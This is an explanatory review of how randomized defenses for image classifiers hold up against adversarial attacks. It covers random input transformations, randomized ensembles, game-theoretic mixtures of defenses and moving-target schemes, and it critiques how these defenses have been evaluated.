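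The imitation networks were poor partly because of their design. Each output pixel could depend only on input up to 11 pixels away, but a random crop of a 224-pixel image can move its contents much farther. The networks were also trained on unaltered photographs, whereas during an attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. In a chain of ten transformations, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future defenses of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that testers can evaluate them properly.

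### An attack with less noise in its gradients

BaRT might have failed because its developers chose the wrong transformations or settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest version they could. They started with 33 transformations and replaced those that were not differentiable with smooth versions. They then used an automatic search to find how often and how strongly to apply each one for the highest accuracy under attack. They tested the result with ordinary EOT, AutoAttack and a new attack of their own. AutoAttack is a widely used package of four attacks, designed for deterministic models, and they ran it using EOT with 10 draws.

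| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary EOT was only about four percentage points short of the new attack. On Imagenette the gap was more than 64 points, and anyone who tested the defense only with ordinary EOT would have judged its robustness excellent.

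The difference comes from the variance of the gradient, meaning how much it changes from draw to draw. For a simple, well-behaved problem, the error left after *T* steps is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Attacks on neural networks are messier than this, so the formula is only a guide. In a long attack the second term dominates, and halving σ then helps as much as taking four times as many steps.

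More draws per step lower σ, but each one requires another gradient computation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a different loss also helps. Ordinary EOT computes the loss separately for each draw, usually as cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct class a probability of *p*, the gradient of this loss with respect to that class's raw score is *p* − 1. A draw with *p* = 0.99 therefore contributes −0.01, while one with *p* = 0.1 contributes −0.9, 90 times as much. A few draws can dominate the average, and different draws dominate at each step.

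The new attack averages the raw scores, known as logits, before it computes any loss:

$$\bar f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(t_i(x)),\qquad L=\max_{j\neq y}\bar f_j-\bar f_y$$

Here *f* gives the logits for one transformed image, *y* is the correct class, and *L* is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. The formula weights every draw equally, regardless of the model's confidence. This loss had the lowest variance of those the researchers measured.

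They also borrowed a technique from transfer attacks, because a random defense resembles an endless ensemble. The attacker builds an example using the members drawn so far, and it must also fool members not yet drawn. Of four techniques designed to improve transferability, only one helped in every setting. It applies to networks with shortcut connections, which let a signal skip some layers, and gives more weight to the gradient through those connections.

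The last ingredient is momentum, which averages over steps deliberately. The attacker keeps a running total *v* of past gradient signs and moves in its direction:

$$v\leftarrow\mu v+\mathrm{sgn}(G)$$

*G* is the latest gradient estimate, and μ determines how quickly old gradients fade. With μ at 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third the weight of a new one. The best μ varied across settings, so the team kept six running totals with different values of μ and averaged them.

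All these changes mattered. On Imagenette, the new loss and the shortcut technique without momentum left the model with 51 percent accuracy. Momentum without the other two left it with 23 percent and took longer to reach that level. All three together left it with 6 percent. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy leveled off, whereas on an ordinary deterministic model an attack with 10 steps comes close to the best known attack. In slides for a conference talk, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand steps.

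Adversarial training worked better without any randomness. A deterministic model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 37.1 percent accuracy under attack on Imagenette and 45.3 percent on CIFAR-10. When Sitawarin's team adversarially trained the random defense itself, its accuracy under attack rose to 41.3 percent on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7 percent on Imagenette. Adversarial training has to attack the model on every training example, so a random defense that takes more computation to attack also takes more to train. The team could run only 50 attack steps per example, too few to produce strong adversarial examples.

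### Why AutoAttack does badly on random models

AutoAttack did worse than ordinary EOT because it saves time by stopping once the model makes a mistake. This works for a deterministic model, which always makes the same mistake on the same image. With a random model, the mistake may have come from one lucky draw and the next draw may give the right answer, so the attacker would do better to continue until the example works on nearly every draw.

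Sitawarin and colleagues also tried a count more generous to the attacker, in which an image was lost if the model misclassified it even once during the attack. Accuracy on Imagenette was still 77.3 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for ordinary EOT under the stricter count.

AutoAttack has a special mode for random models, which runs only two of its attacks and averages over 20 draws. It did even worse, leaving accuracy at 88.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent without any attack. Under the more generous count, accuracy fell to 83.8 percent. A developer who followed the recommended procedure for random models could therefore miss almost all of the weakness that the new attack exposed.

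### Training a model to ignore its own defense

A future defense with even more randomness might still work despite better attacks, but Gao and colleagues found a problem that grows as randomness increases. If a classifier is invariant to the transformations, meaning it gives the same answer to an image whichever one the defense applies, the defense adds no protection because an attacker can ignore it and attack the underlying model. Yet developers try to train classifiers to have this invariance, because without it the defense would ruin accuracy on clean images.

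The team showed the conflict in an example where each input is a single number. Inputs from the positive class follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs from the negative class have mean −1. An undefended classifier labels an input positive if it is above zero. The attacker can raise or lower the input by up to 0.5. The defense adds a random number, also with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, to the input before it reaches the classifier.

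At first the classifier still uses zero as its threshold. Retraining then moves the threshold to 1, which makes up for the average shift. Finally, the classifier takes a majority vote over very many draws, which cancels the noise and restores the undefended classifier exactly. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the results are as follows:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack, share of all inputs | Correct under attack, share of inputs correct before it |
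|---|---|---|---|
| Defense added | ½[Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 0.711 | ½[Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] = 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Retrained | Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 | Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Retrained, with voting | Φ(1) = 0.841 | Φ(0.5) = 0.691 | 0.822 |

The last column shows Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, which falls as the model becomes more invariant. The defense looks strongest at first because the measure excludes the many inputs near the threshold on which the defense has already caused errors. At that stage, it classifies 92 percent of positive inputs correctly but only half of the negative ones.

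The order reverses when the measure is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The newly added defense is then the worst of the three at 0.609, and removing its effect altogether gives the best result, 0.691. Whether the defense seems to help or harm therefore depends on the measure.

The result also depends on the size of the budget. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* uses a budget of 1 in its appendix, at which exactly half of all inputs remain correct at every stage. With a budget of 1.5, the shares are 0.391, 0.362 and 0.309, so the newly added defense does best. An attack that strong pushes most inputs past the threshold, and the noise moves some of them back. In this example, noise improves the result only when the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

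Gao and colleagues also trained image models, since a one-dimensional example cannot prove anything about them. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette photographs and attacked the model before and after retraining it on transformed images. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90 percent, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100 percent. With strong Gaussian noise, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen wrong answer before retraining, but succeeded much more often afterward. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary for a wider audience, they report finding no evidence that random input transformations help against a white-box attacker. Noise did hinder black-box attackers who could send only a few queries.

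### Tests of recent proposals

Developers have continued to propose random defenses, and most now include some form of EOT in their tests. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents oscillatory predictive learning, which builds a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. The network had 86.8 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. These are its results at a budget of 8/255:

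| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 81.8% |
| AutoAttack's random mode, 20 draws | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps with 5 draws each | 76.1% |
| Examples made on a separate ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

Using five draws is not a serious fault by itself, since Gao and colleagues broke several defenses with one. The total effort matters more. A PGD run of 100 steps with five draws computes 500 gradients, whereas the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps. Accuracy also fell with more PGD steps, from 79.8 percent after 10 to 76.5 after 50 and 76.1 after 100. The paper takes this steady fall as a sign that the gradients are informative. They may be informative and still be noisy, and the test stopped well before the point where accuracy leveled off in the 2022 experiments.

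The last row of the table gives a stronger reason for doubt. As with activation pruning, examples made on another network did more damage than the white-box attacks, so the white-box attacks missed adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result further, so this evidence supports a figure of at most 70.6 percent.

Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92 percent but lowered accuracy under attack to 0.03 percent. This sudden drop might reflect a real loss of robustness, or gradients might work properly only in the four-dimensional network. Two further experiments could help settle the matter. A tester could make adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network and try them on the two-dimensional one. A tester could also start the oscillators in fixed states, which the design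 allows, to remove the randomness and see how much robustness remains.

*DRIFT* (2025) is designed to counter EOT. It places four small filters in front of an image classifier and trains them so that their gradients point in different directions, which should give an attacker who averages them a muddled signal. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, one defended network kept 74.3 percent accuracy against AutoAttack, but the attacker in that test knew the classifier and not the filters. The paper also reports that DRIFT outperformed earlier random defenses against attacks that used BPDA and EOT.

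The mathematical argument for DRIFT limits how well an example made on one filter transfers to the others, but it does not cover EOT, which attacks all the filters together. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, which would be perfect disagreement by DRIFT's measure. Their average still has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so a small step along it raises the loss for all four filters. With only four filters, the attacker can also compute the average exactly instead of sampling. DRIFT may still resist EOT in practice, but this does not follow from the theory, so only tests with strong attacks can show it.

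Some defenses that sound random are deterministic. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that shifts the image by a few pixels, computes the network's internal features for each shift, realigns the features and averages them. The method allows random shifts, but the tested version uses every whole-pixel shift up to a limit, or 49 shifts for a limit of three pixels. The average is therefore fixed, and an attacker can compute its gradient without EOT.

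The team ran such an attack on a CIFAR-10 network that already had adversarial training. Against PGD with 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 46.4 percent without the averaging. With the averaging, it was 55.2 percent if the attacker ignored the defense and 52.4 percent if the attacker computed gradients through every shift. The gain of six percentage points against the informed attacker therefore comes from a meaningful test, though the paper reports no AutoAttack result for that attacker. Most of its other results, including those for depth estimation and stereo vision, come from attackers who ignored the averaging.

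Lao and colleagues also argue that the computing resources an attack requires protect the system. Computing gradients through all 49 shifts for one ImageNet-sized image raises the attacker's memory use from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes, which they consider impractical on standard hardware. But the processors used to test BaRT in 2019 already had 32 gigabytes each. An attacker could also save memory by running all the shifts once to obtain the average, then running them again one at a time to collect each one's part of the gradient. This takes longer but needs little more memory than a single shift.

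*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested its defense with 1, 5 and 10 draws per step, and with up to 100 in an appendix. Testing several settings is more informative than testing one because it shows whether the attack is still improving as draws are added. However, the tests used Square Attack, so the results apply only to black-box attackers. The defense multiplies every raw score by the same random factor, so if the factor is positive, the highest score stays the highest. An attacker with a copy of the model can leave the factor out and attack the ordinary classifier.

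*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claim of robustness to black-box attackers who transfer examples from another model. Its method, SAFER, makes several randomly altered views of each image and combines the model's answers, giving more weight to those it rates as reliable. When the researchers used an EOT attack that averaged gradients over new views at every step, SAFER's weighting performed almost identically to a plain average, so they attributed the weakness to the random alterations themselves.

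## Does combining several models, or drawing one at random, help?

Random changes to the input still leave the attacker with only one model to fool. A defender can instead use several models and hope that no small change fools them all. In experiments, a small change that fools every model usually exists, even when adversarial examples made for one model rarely fool the others. Ensembles gain a few percentage points of accuracy under attack when every member is already adversarially trained.

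### Ensembles that vote or average

The first ensemble defenses combined several weak defenses, and in 2017 Warren He and colleagues found that the combinations were still weak. Other researchers then trained the members of an ensemble to differ from one another. ADP encourages them to disagree about which wrong answers are plausible, GAL pushes their gradients in different directions, and EMPIR includes networks that calculate with very low numerical precision. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, including ADP and EMPIR. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that most of the thirteen had already passed tests with adaptive attacks.

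Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, later attacked groups of three small CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.03. The three members' average accuracy on the altered images was 0.4 percent with ADP, 0.9 percent with GAL and 1.9 percent with DVERGE, a newer method that trains the members to have different weaknesses. A majority vote needs two of the three members to be right, so its accuracy could have been at most 0.6, 1.4 and 2.9 percent, respectively. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, also found that leading attacks could not reliably evaluate ensembles trained for low transferability.

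In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble inside a single classifier, which reads an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Jie Zhang and colleagues (not the RAND team) later broke this defense and traced much of its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

Ensembles of adversarially trained models do better. MRBoost trains such models one after another and averages their scores. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured 46.3 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with four small networks, compared with 42.0 percent for one. But four networks need four times the computation, and a single larger network with ordinary adversarial training reached 46.2 percent using slightly less computation than the four.

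Averaging models can make them easier to fool than either one alone. Suppose an attacker can fool model A on one tenth of the images and model B on a different tenth, and each model is very confident when it is wrong. The confident mistake then outweighs the other model's right answer, so the averaged ensemble fails on one fifth of the images, twice as many as either model alone. If the defender instead draws one of the two models at random, an attack on those images works only half the time, and the overall failure rate stays at one tenth.

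### Boosted adversarial training

Drawing one model per query also takes little compute, because only that model has to run. The best-known method for training such a randomized ensemble is boosted adversarial training, which Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. The defender trains one model with adversarial training, makes adversarial examples against it from the training images, and then trains a second model to classify those examples correctly. Each query goes to the first model with 80 percent probability and to the second with 20 percent.

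Adding a second model is meant to help because an attack on the first should fail on the second. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two groups of points, where an attacker can push eight points of one group across a classifier's boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary and lowers that number to seven. Drawing at random, with equal probability, between the original classifier and a second one makes six of the eight old attacks work only half the time, while the other two still always work. It also creates three new attacks that work half the time, so the expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

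Pinot and colleagues used EOT to test their ensemble of two models. The attacker knew the probability of drawing each model, so the gradient of the expected loss was exactly 0.8 times the first model's gradient plus 0.2 times the second's, and did not have to be estimated from random draws. They calculated the ensemble's accuracy exactly too, using the same weights. After 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, the ensemble kept 55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40 and 26 percent. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 83 to 80 percent.

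The ensemble's 55 percent accuracy under attack is doubtful. If its first model was as robust as the single model, an attack on that model alone would reduce the model's accuracy to 42 percent. Even if the second model classified every image correctly, the ensemble would score 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6 percent. The attack on both models would therefore have done slightly less damage than an attack that ignored the second one.

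### How an exact EOT attack can fail

The problem is easiest to see when the defender draws one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. Both classify an image correctly, and the image is 0.8 away from each classifier's boundary. The shortest paths from the image to the two boundaries are 120 degrees apart, and the attacker may move the image a total distance of at most 1.

An EOT attack maximizes the average loss. With the usual logistic loss, a classifier whose boundary is still a distance *m* away contributes ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where *m* is negative once the image has crossed the boundary. The attacker's two main choices compare as follows:

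| Direction of the change | Progress toward each boundary | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the routes | 0.5 and 0.5 | ln(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.554 | 100% |
| Straight at the first boundary | 1.0 and −0.5 | ½[ln(1 + e^0.2) + ln(1 + e^−1.3)] = 0.520 | 50% |

The midway direction has the highest average loss, so an attacker who computes the average perfectly will choose it and fool neither classifier. A tester would then record 100 percent accuracy, although the true figure is 50 percent. The attacker can always fool one classifier but can never get more than 0.5 of the way toward both at once. If the two routes were less than about 74 degrees apart, the midway direction would cross both boundaries and EOT would succeed completely.

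EOT fails here because it maximizes loss as a substitute for errors. The loss rises whenever the image moves closer to a boundary, even if it doesn't cross. Maximizing the expected number of errors would be correct, but that number changes only when the image crosses a boundary, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the flaw is general for linear classifiers. If classifier *i* has weights *wᵢ* and the defender draws it with probability *αᵢ*, the gradient of the expected loss is

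$$g=-y\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,\qquad 0<\lambda_i<1$$

where *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class. This is the gradient an attacker would get from a single linear classifier with blended weights, which the defender never uses. In an extreme case, the two routes point in opposite directions and the two gradients cancel, so the attack never moves. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be arbitrarily ineffective.

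More computation does not solve the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD on the expected loss against an ensemble built with boosted adversarial training. They measured 62.8 percent accuracy when the attack used one random starting point, and 63.0 percent when it used ten and kept the highest-loss result each time. Training methods that push the models' gradients apart, such as GAL, make this kind of attack look even weaker without necessarily making the models more robust.

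### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), aims at one model at a time and checks its progress by counting errors. It works as follows:

1. Rank the models from the most to the least likely to be drawn.
2. Take the next model and approximate it near the current image by a linear classifier. Find the closest decision boundary and the shortest route to it.
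3. Add a push along that route to the change made so far in this round. If the boundary is within reach of one step, make the push strong enough to cross it. Then scale the combined change back to the allowed step size.
4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy on the new image, and keep the new change unless accuracy has risen.
5. After trying every model, start another round from the resulting image.

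In the two-classifier example, ARC immediately fools the first classifier, which lowers accuracy to 50 percent. For linear classifiers that all start out correct, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

They then rebuilt the 2020 defense on four datasets, including ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The defense used the first model about 90 percent of the time and the second about 10 percent, because these probabilities gave the best accuracy under PGD on the expected loss. The attack budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

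| Dataset | One model, PGD | One model, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble appeared to be 15 percentage points better than a single model, but under ARC it was five points worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison slightly exaggerates this deficit because they attacked the single model with PGD rather than ARC. With ARC against both, the ensemble is less than two points worse on three of the datasets and three points better on SVHN.

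The second model adds so little because it has almost no robustness of its own. It resists examples made for the first model, but attacks aimed at it reduce its accuracy to zero on all four datasets. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing each model on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under ARC was highest when the defender always used the first model.

They also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, drawing each with equal probability. Each network correctly classified about 87 percent of the examples made for another, so transferability was low. PGD on the expected loss reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.4 percent, and ARC reduced it to 14.9 percent, which means that an ARC example fooled more than 2.5 of the three networks on average. Low transferability means that an attack on one network seldom fools another, but a change designed to fool all of them may still exist.

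### When a random draw can help

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when drawing between two models can improve robustness. Let *η₁* and *η₂* be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each model fail. Let *P* be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. Randomization beats the better model only if

$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

When this condition holds, the best choice is to draw each model half the time, and the ensemble's failure rate is

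$$\eta=\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$$

For example, suppose an attacker can fool each model on 50 percent of the images, and *P* is 10 percent. The ensemble's failure rate is then 45 percent, five points lower than either model's. If the condition does not hold, using the better model alone works at least as well as the ensemble. So with two models, some other choice always does at least as well as probabilities such as 90 and 10 percent.

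Boosted adversarial training almost guarantees that the condition will fail, because it produces one fairly robust model and one with no robustness. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, PGD could fool the first model on 54 percent of the images and the second on all of them, so *P* would have to exceed 46 percent for the condition to hold. Dbouk and Shanbhag also showed that if a two-model ensemble fails less often than either model alone, its failure rate is still at least half the larger of *η₁* and *η₂*. This ensemble's accuracy therefore could not have exceeded 50 percent, whatever the probabilities, and the reported 61.1 percent was impossible.

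The same limit shows that ARC missed some adversarial examples on SVHN. ARC fooled the first model on 51 percent of the images and the second on all of them, so the ensemble's true accuracy could be at most 50 percent, but the accuracy measured with ARC was 52.0 percent. The ensemble's three-point advantage over a single model is therefore at least partly an error in the test.

For more than two models, ranked from the lowest failure rate to the highest, the limits are

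$$\min_k\frac{\eta_k}{k}\le\eta\le\eta_M$$

where *M* is the number of models. A random draw is thus never worse than the worst member. The lower limit shows how far an ideal ensemble could go. Five models that each fail on 58 percent of images could in theory bring the failure rate down to 11.6 percent, but only if their weaknesses hardly overlapped. As a rule of thumb, a second model should fail at most twice as often as the first, and a third at most 1.5 times as often as the second.

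Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. The first model gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later model starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole current ensemble, including itself, so that training also targets its own robustness. The method also recalculates the probability of drawing each model during training.

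With five small networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE kept 47.4 percent accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0 percent for one model. Five models that were adversarially trained independently, and differed only in their random starting weights, kept 45.8 percent, so independent training alone gave about 70 percent of BARRE's gain over a single model. Four BARRE networks matched four averaged MRBoost networks, at 46.4 and 46.3 percent, with a quarter of the computation per query, though the defender still has to store all four.

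The actual gain is about five points, far from the theoretical limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute this shortfall to the transferability of adversarial examples, which keeps *P* small in practice.

### Climbing from one fooled model to several

ARC aims at each model separately, so it can miss a small region where two models both fail. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared ARC with PGD applied to the expected loss, using pairs of linear classifiers and varying the angle between them from 0 to 180 degrees. Each attack was better at some angles.

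Their lattice climber attack combines the two approaches. It keeps a pool of models that the current image fools and tries to add one model at a time, usually starting with the most likely to be drawn. For each candidate, it runs PGD against the enlarged pool and keeps the candidate only if the attack can fool every model in that pool. The name comes from a diagram of all the groups of models that an attacker can fool together, in which the attack climbs from smaller groups to larger ones.

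The attack also uses a different loss. For each model in the pool, PGD minimizes

$$\max(m,0)$$

where *m* is the correct class's lead over a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The loss is zero once the model is wrong, so the attack spends no further effort on that model and concentrates on those still giving the right answer. In the two-classifier example, the attack fools the first classifier, tries to fool both, finds that it cannot, and keeps its first success.

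For linear classifiers with two classes, the attack always ends with a group of fooled models to which the attacker could not add another. Fooling a different group might still do more damage, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that finding the most damaging change is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large ensemble. For neural networks, the attack is not guaranteed to end with a group that cannot be extended. It keeps any change that raises the ensemble's error and then resets the pool to the models that are currently wrong.

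These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.03, with the number of models in parentheses:

| Ensemble | PGD on expected loss | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (3) | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| GAL (3) | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL (8) | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| DVERGE (3) | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| DVERGE (8) | 31.7% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial training (3) | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
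| Adversarial training (8) | 47.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| BARRE (5) | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

The lattice climber was the strongest attack on most of the ensembles, but PGD on the expected loss did far better against eight GAL models. A tester who used only one of the three attacks would have overrated at least one ensemble. Running all three and keeping the most damaging example for each image would give results no higher than the lowest in each row.

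The new attack lowered BARRE's accuracy 3.8 percentage points further than ARC had. That drop equals most of BARRE's earlier gain over a single model, though the two experiments used slightly different budgets, and a better attack might lower the single model's accuracy too. Adding adversarially trained members helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 42.4 percent with three members to 44.3 percent with eight.

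### Mixing defenses by game theory

A defender can also mix different kinds of defense. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined BaRT, adversarially trained networks, spiking networks (which imitate the pulses of nerve cells) and Trash is Treasure. Trash is Treasure runs an attack on one model and gives the altered image to a second model trained to classify such images. Adversarial examples made for one defense fooled another only about 22 percent of the time on average.

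The researchers treated the choice of defense as a game. They made a table with a row for each defense and a column for each attack, and entered the accuracy that remained for each pair. They then used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to set the probability of drawing each defense so that expected accuracy against the strongest attack in the table was as high as possible. A defender could also choose a group of models that vote or average their scores.

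Rathbun and colleagues needed strong attacks to fill in the table. For the two random defenses, they developed the Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME), which combines EOT with momentum, as the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues does. The lowest accuracy that Rathbun and colleagues report for BaRT with ten transformations is 23.2 percent. Their summary of the best attack on each defense gives 43.5 percent for the same version, so it seems to use a result from a weaker setting of MIME. A second attack, MAGE, adds up the gradients of several defenses and adjusts their weights during the attack, using averaged gradients for the random defenses.

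On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 63 percent accuracy under the most damaging attack in the study, compared with 45 percent for the best single defense. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 24.5 and 11 percent. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.2 percent.

However, the game's guarantee covers only the attacks in the table. Suppose one attack leaves defense A with 10 percent accuracy and defense B with 80, and another attack does the reverse. Drawing each defense half the time guarantees 45 percent against these two attacks. If someone finds a third attack that leaves both defenses with 15 percent, the guarantee falls to 15 percent, whatever the probabilities. The DVERGE networks showed that such joint attacks can exist even when attacks on one model rarely transfer to another. MAGE attacks several defenses together, but it follows a weighted sum of gradients, as PGD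 on the expected loss does, and the study did not include ARC. The 63 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the mixture's robustness.

The paper's headline gain of 37.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 comes from a version that can reject an image when the models' votes produce no clear winner. This version scored 82.3 percent under attack, but that score counts rejected adversarial examples as successes even though the system has not identified the object. This version's accuracy on clean images was 82.9 percent, more than 13 points lower than without rejection.

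## Does switching or regenerating models in the field help?

Changing models over time protects against an attack prepared on an old model when the attacker has only that old copy and the new model makes different mistakes. It works much less well when the attacker knows how the defender makes new models, because the attacker can make similar ones and practice on those.

### Choosing a network by solving a game

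Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, worked out how a defender should switch among networks that the attacker already knows. The method has four steps:

1. Train several networks for the same task.
2. Build one attack against each network, and measure how often each attack fools every network.
3. Estimate α, the share of inputs that will come from an attacker, and calculate the best probability for each network.
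4. Use those probabilities to draw one network for each input.

The third step treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender commits to the probabilities. The attacker learns them by watching the system and then picks the attack that works best against them. In simplified form, the defender solves

$$\max_{p}\left[\alpha\,\min_{u}\sum_n p_n(100-e_{n,u})+(1-\alpha)\sum_n p_n a_n\right]$$

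where *pₙ* is the probability of drawing network *n*, *aₙ* is its clean accuracy in percent, and *eₙ,ᵤ* is the percentage of images on which attack *u* fools it. If nobody attacks, the best choice is always the most accurate network. As attacks become more common, the defender spreads the probability over several networks.

The researchers tested three networks on handwritten digits, using a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3. When every input was adversarial, the best mix used a convolutional network 27.4 percent of the time, a simple multilayer network 6.1 percent and a recurrent network 66.5 percent. Against this mix, the attack made for the convolutional network succeeds on 0.274 × 88.4 + 0.061 × 63.6 + 0.665 × 64.3, or about 71 percent of images, and the attacks made for the other two networks do equally well. Choosing the networks with equal probability would let the best attack succeed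 76 percent of the time, and the best single network would fail 88 percent of the time. With six ImageNet networks, MTDeep kept 42 percent accuracy, while no single network kept more than about 22 percent.

Despite its name, MTDeep is mathematically a randomized ensemble, because its members and probabilities stay fixed. A single change to an image may fool several of its members at once, as with the ensembles that the ARC attack defeated. Sengupta and colleagues did not test for this, because each of their attacks targeted a single network. For ImageNet they used universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image and are usually weaker than attacks tailored to each image. The 42 percent is therefore an upper limit on MTDeep's robustness.

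In a further test on adversarially trained digit networks, the paper reports that MTDeep misclassified 24 percent of images and the best single network 20 percent, even though a correct solution to the game can't do worse than the best single network. The published fooling rates imply an error rate of about 16 percent for the best mixture and 23 percent for choosing networks with equal probability, so the 24 percent figure is probably for equal probabilities. The rates for the strongest attack also come from only 20 images, so a gap of four percentage points is less than one image.

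### How much of an old attack survives a switch

The value of a switch depends on transferability. These fooling rates from Sengupta and colleagues show how much it varies:

| Attack made for | Images fooled there | Defender switches to | Images fooled after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (digits) | 90.4% | Convolutional network | 25.4% |
| Convolutional network (digits) | 88.4% | Recurrent network | 64.3% |
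| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 78.3% | GoogLeNet | 39.2% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 78.3% | VGG-19 | 73.5% |

Switching from the recurrent network to the convolutional one forces the attacker to start again on most images, but switching the other way helps much less. Switching between VGG-16 and VGG-19 barely helps the defender because the two designs are nearly the same, except that VGG-19 has a few more layers.

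Sengupta and colleagues summarize a set of networks by its differential immunity, which simplifies to

$$\delta=\min_u\left(1-\frac{l_u}{h_u+1}\right)$$

Here *hᵤ* and *lᵤ* are the percentages of images on which attack *u* fools the most and the least affected network.

A value near 1 means that every attack badly affects at least one network and hardly affects another. The three digit-recognition networks scored only 0.29. The attack on the convolutional network determined this score, because it fooled even the least affected network on 63.6 percent of images. The measure can be misleading for larger sets, because one resistant network can produce a high score even if an attack fools all the others.

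### Making new models on the device

Manufacturers usually install the same model in every product, so an attacker who extracts it from one unit can prepare adversarial examples for all of them. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that each device make its own models after delivery. Their defense, fMTD, works as follows:

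1. The device adds random noise to the weights of the factory model.
2. It retrains the result on stored training data until accuracy stops improving. The researchers call the new network a fork.
3. It repeats this until it has, for example, 20 forks.
4. It runs the forks on each image and takes a majority vote.
5. If too many forks disagree, it flags the image as a possible attack and can ask a person to classify it.
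6. It makes new forks when idle, such as while an electric car charges overnight, and retires the oldest.

Making 20 small road-sign networks took about 45 minutes on an embedded NVIDIA board. Running all 20 on every image is also slow, so the device can start with three and stop once they agree. This made classification up to five times faster.

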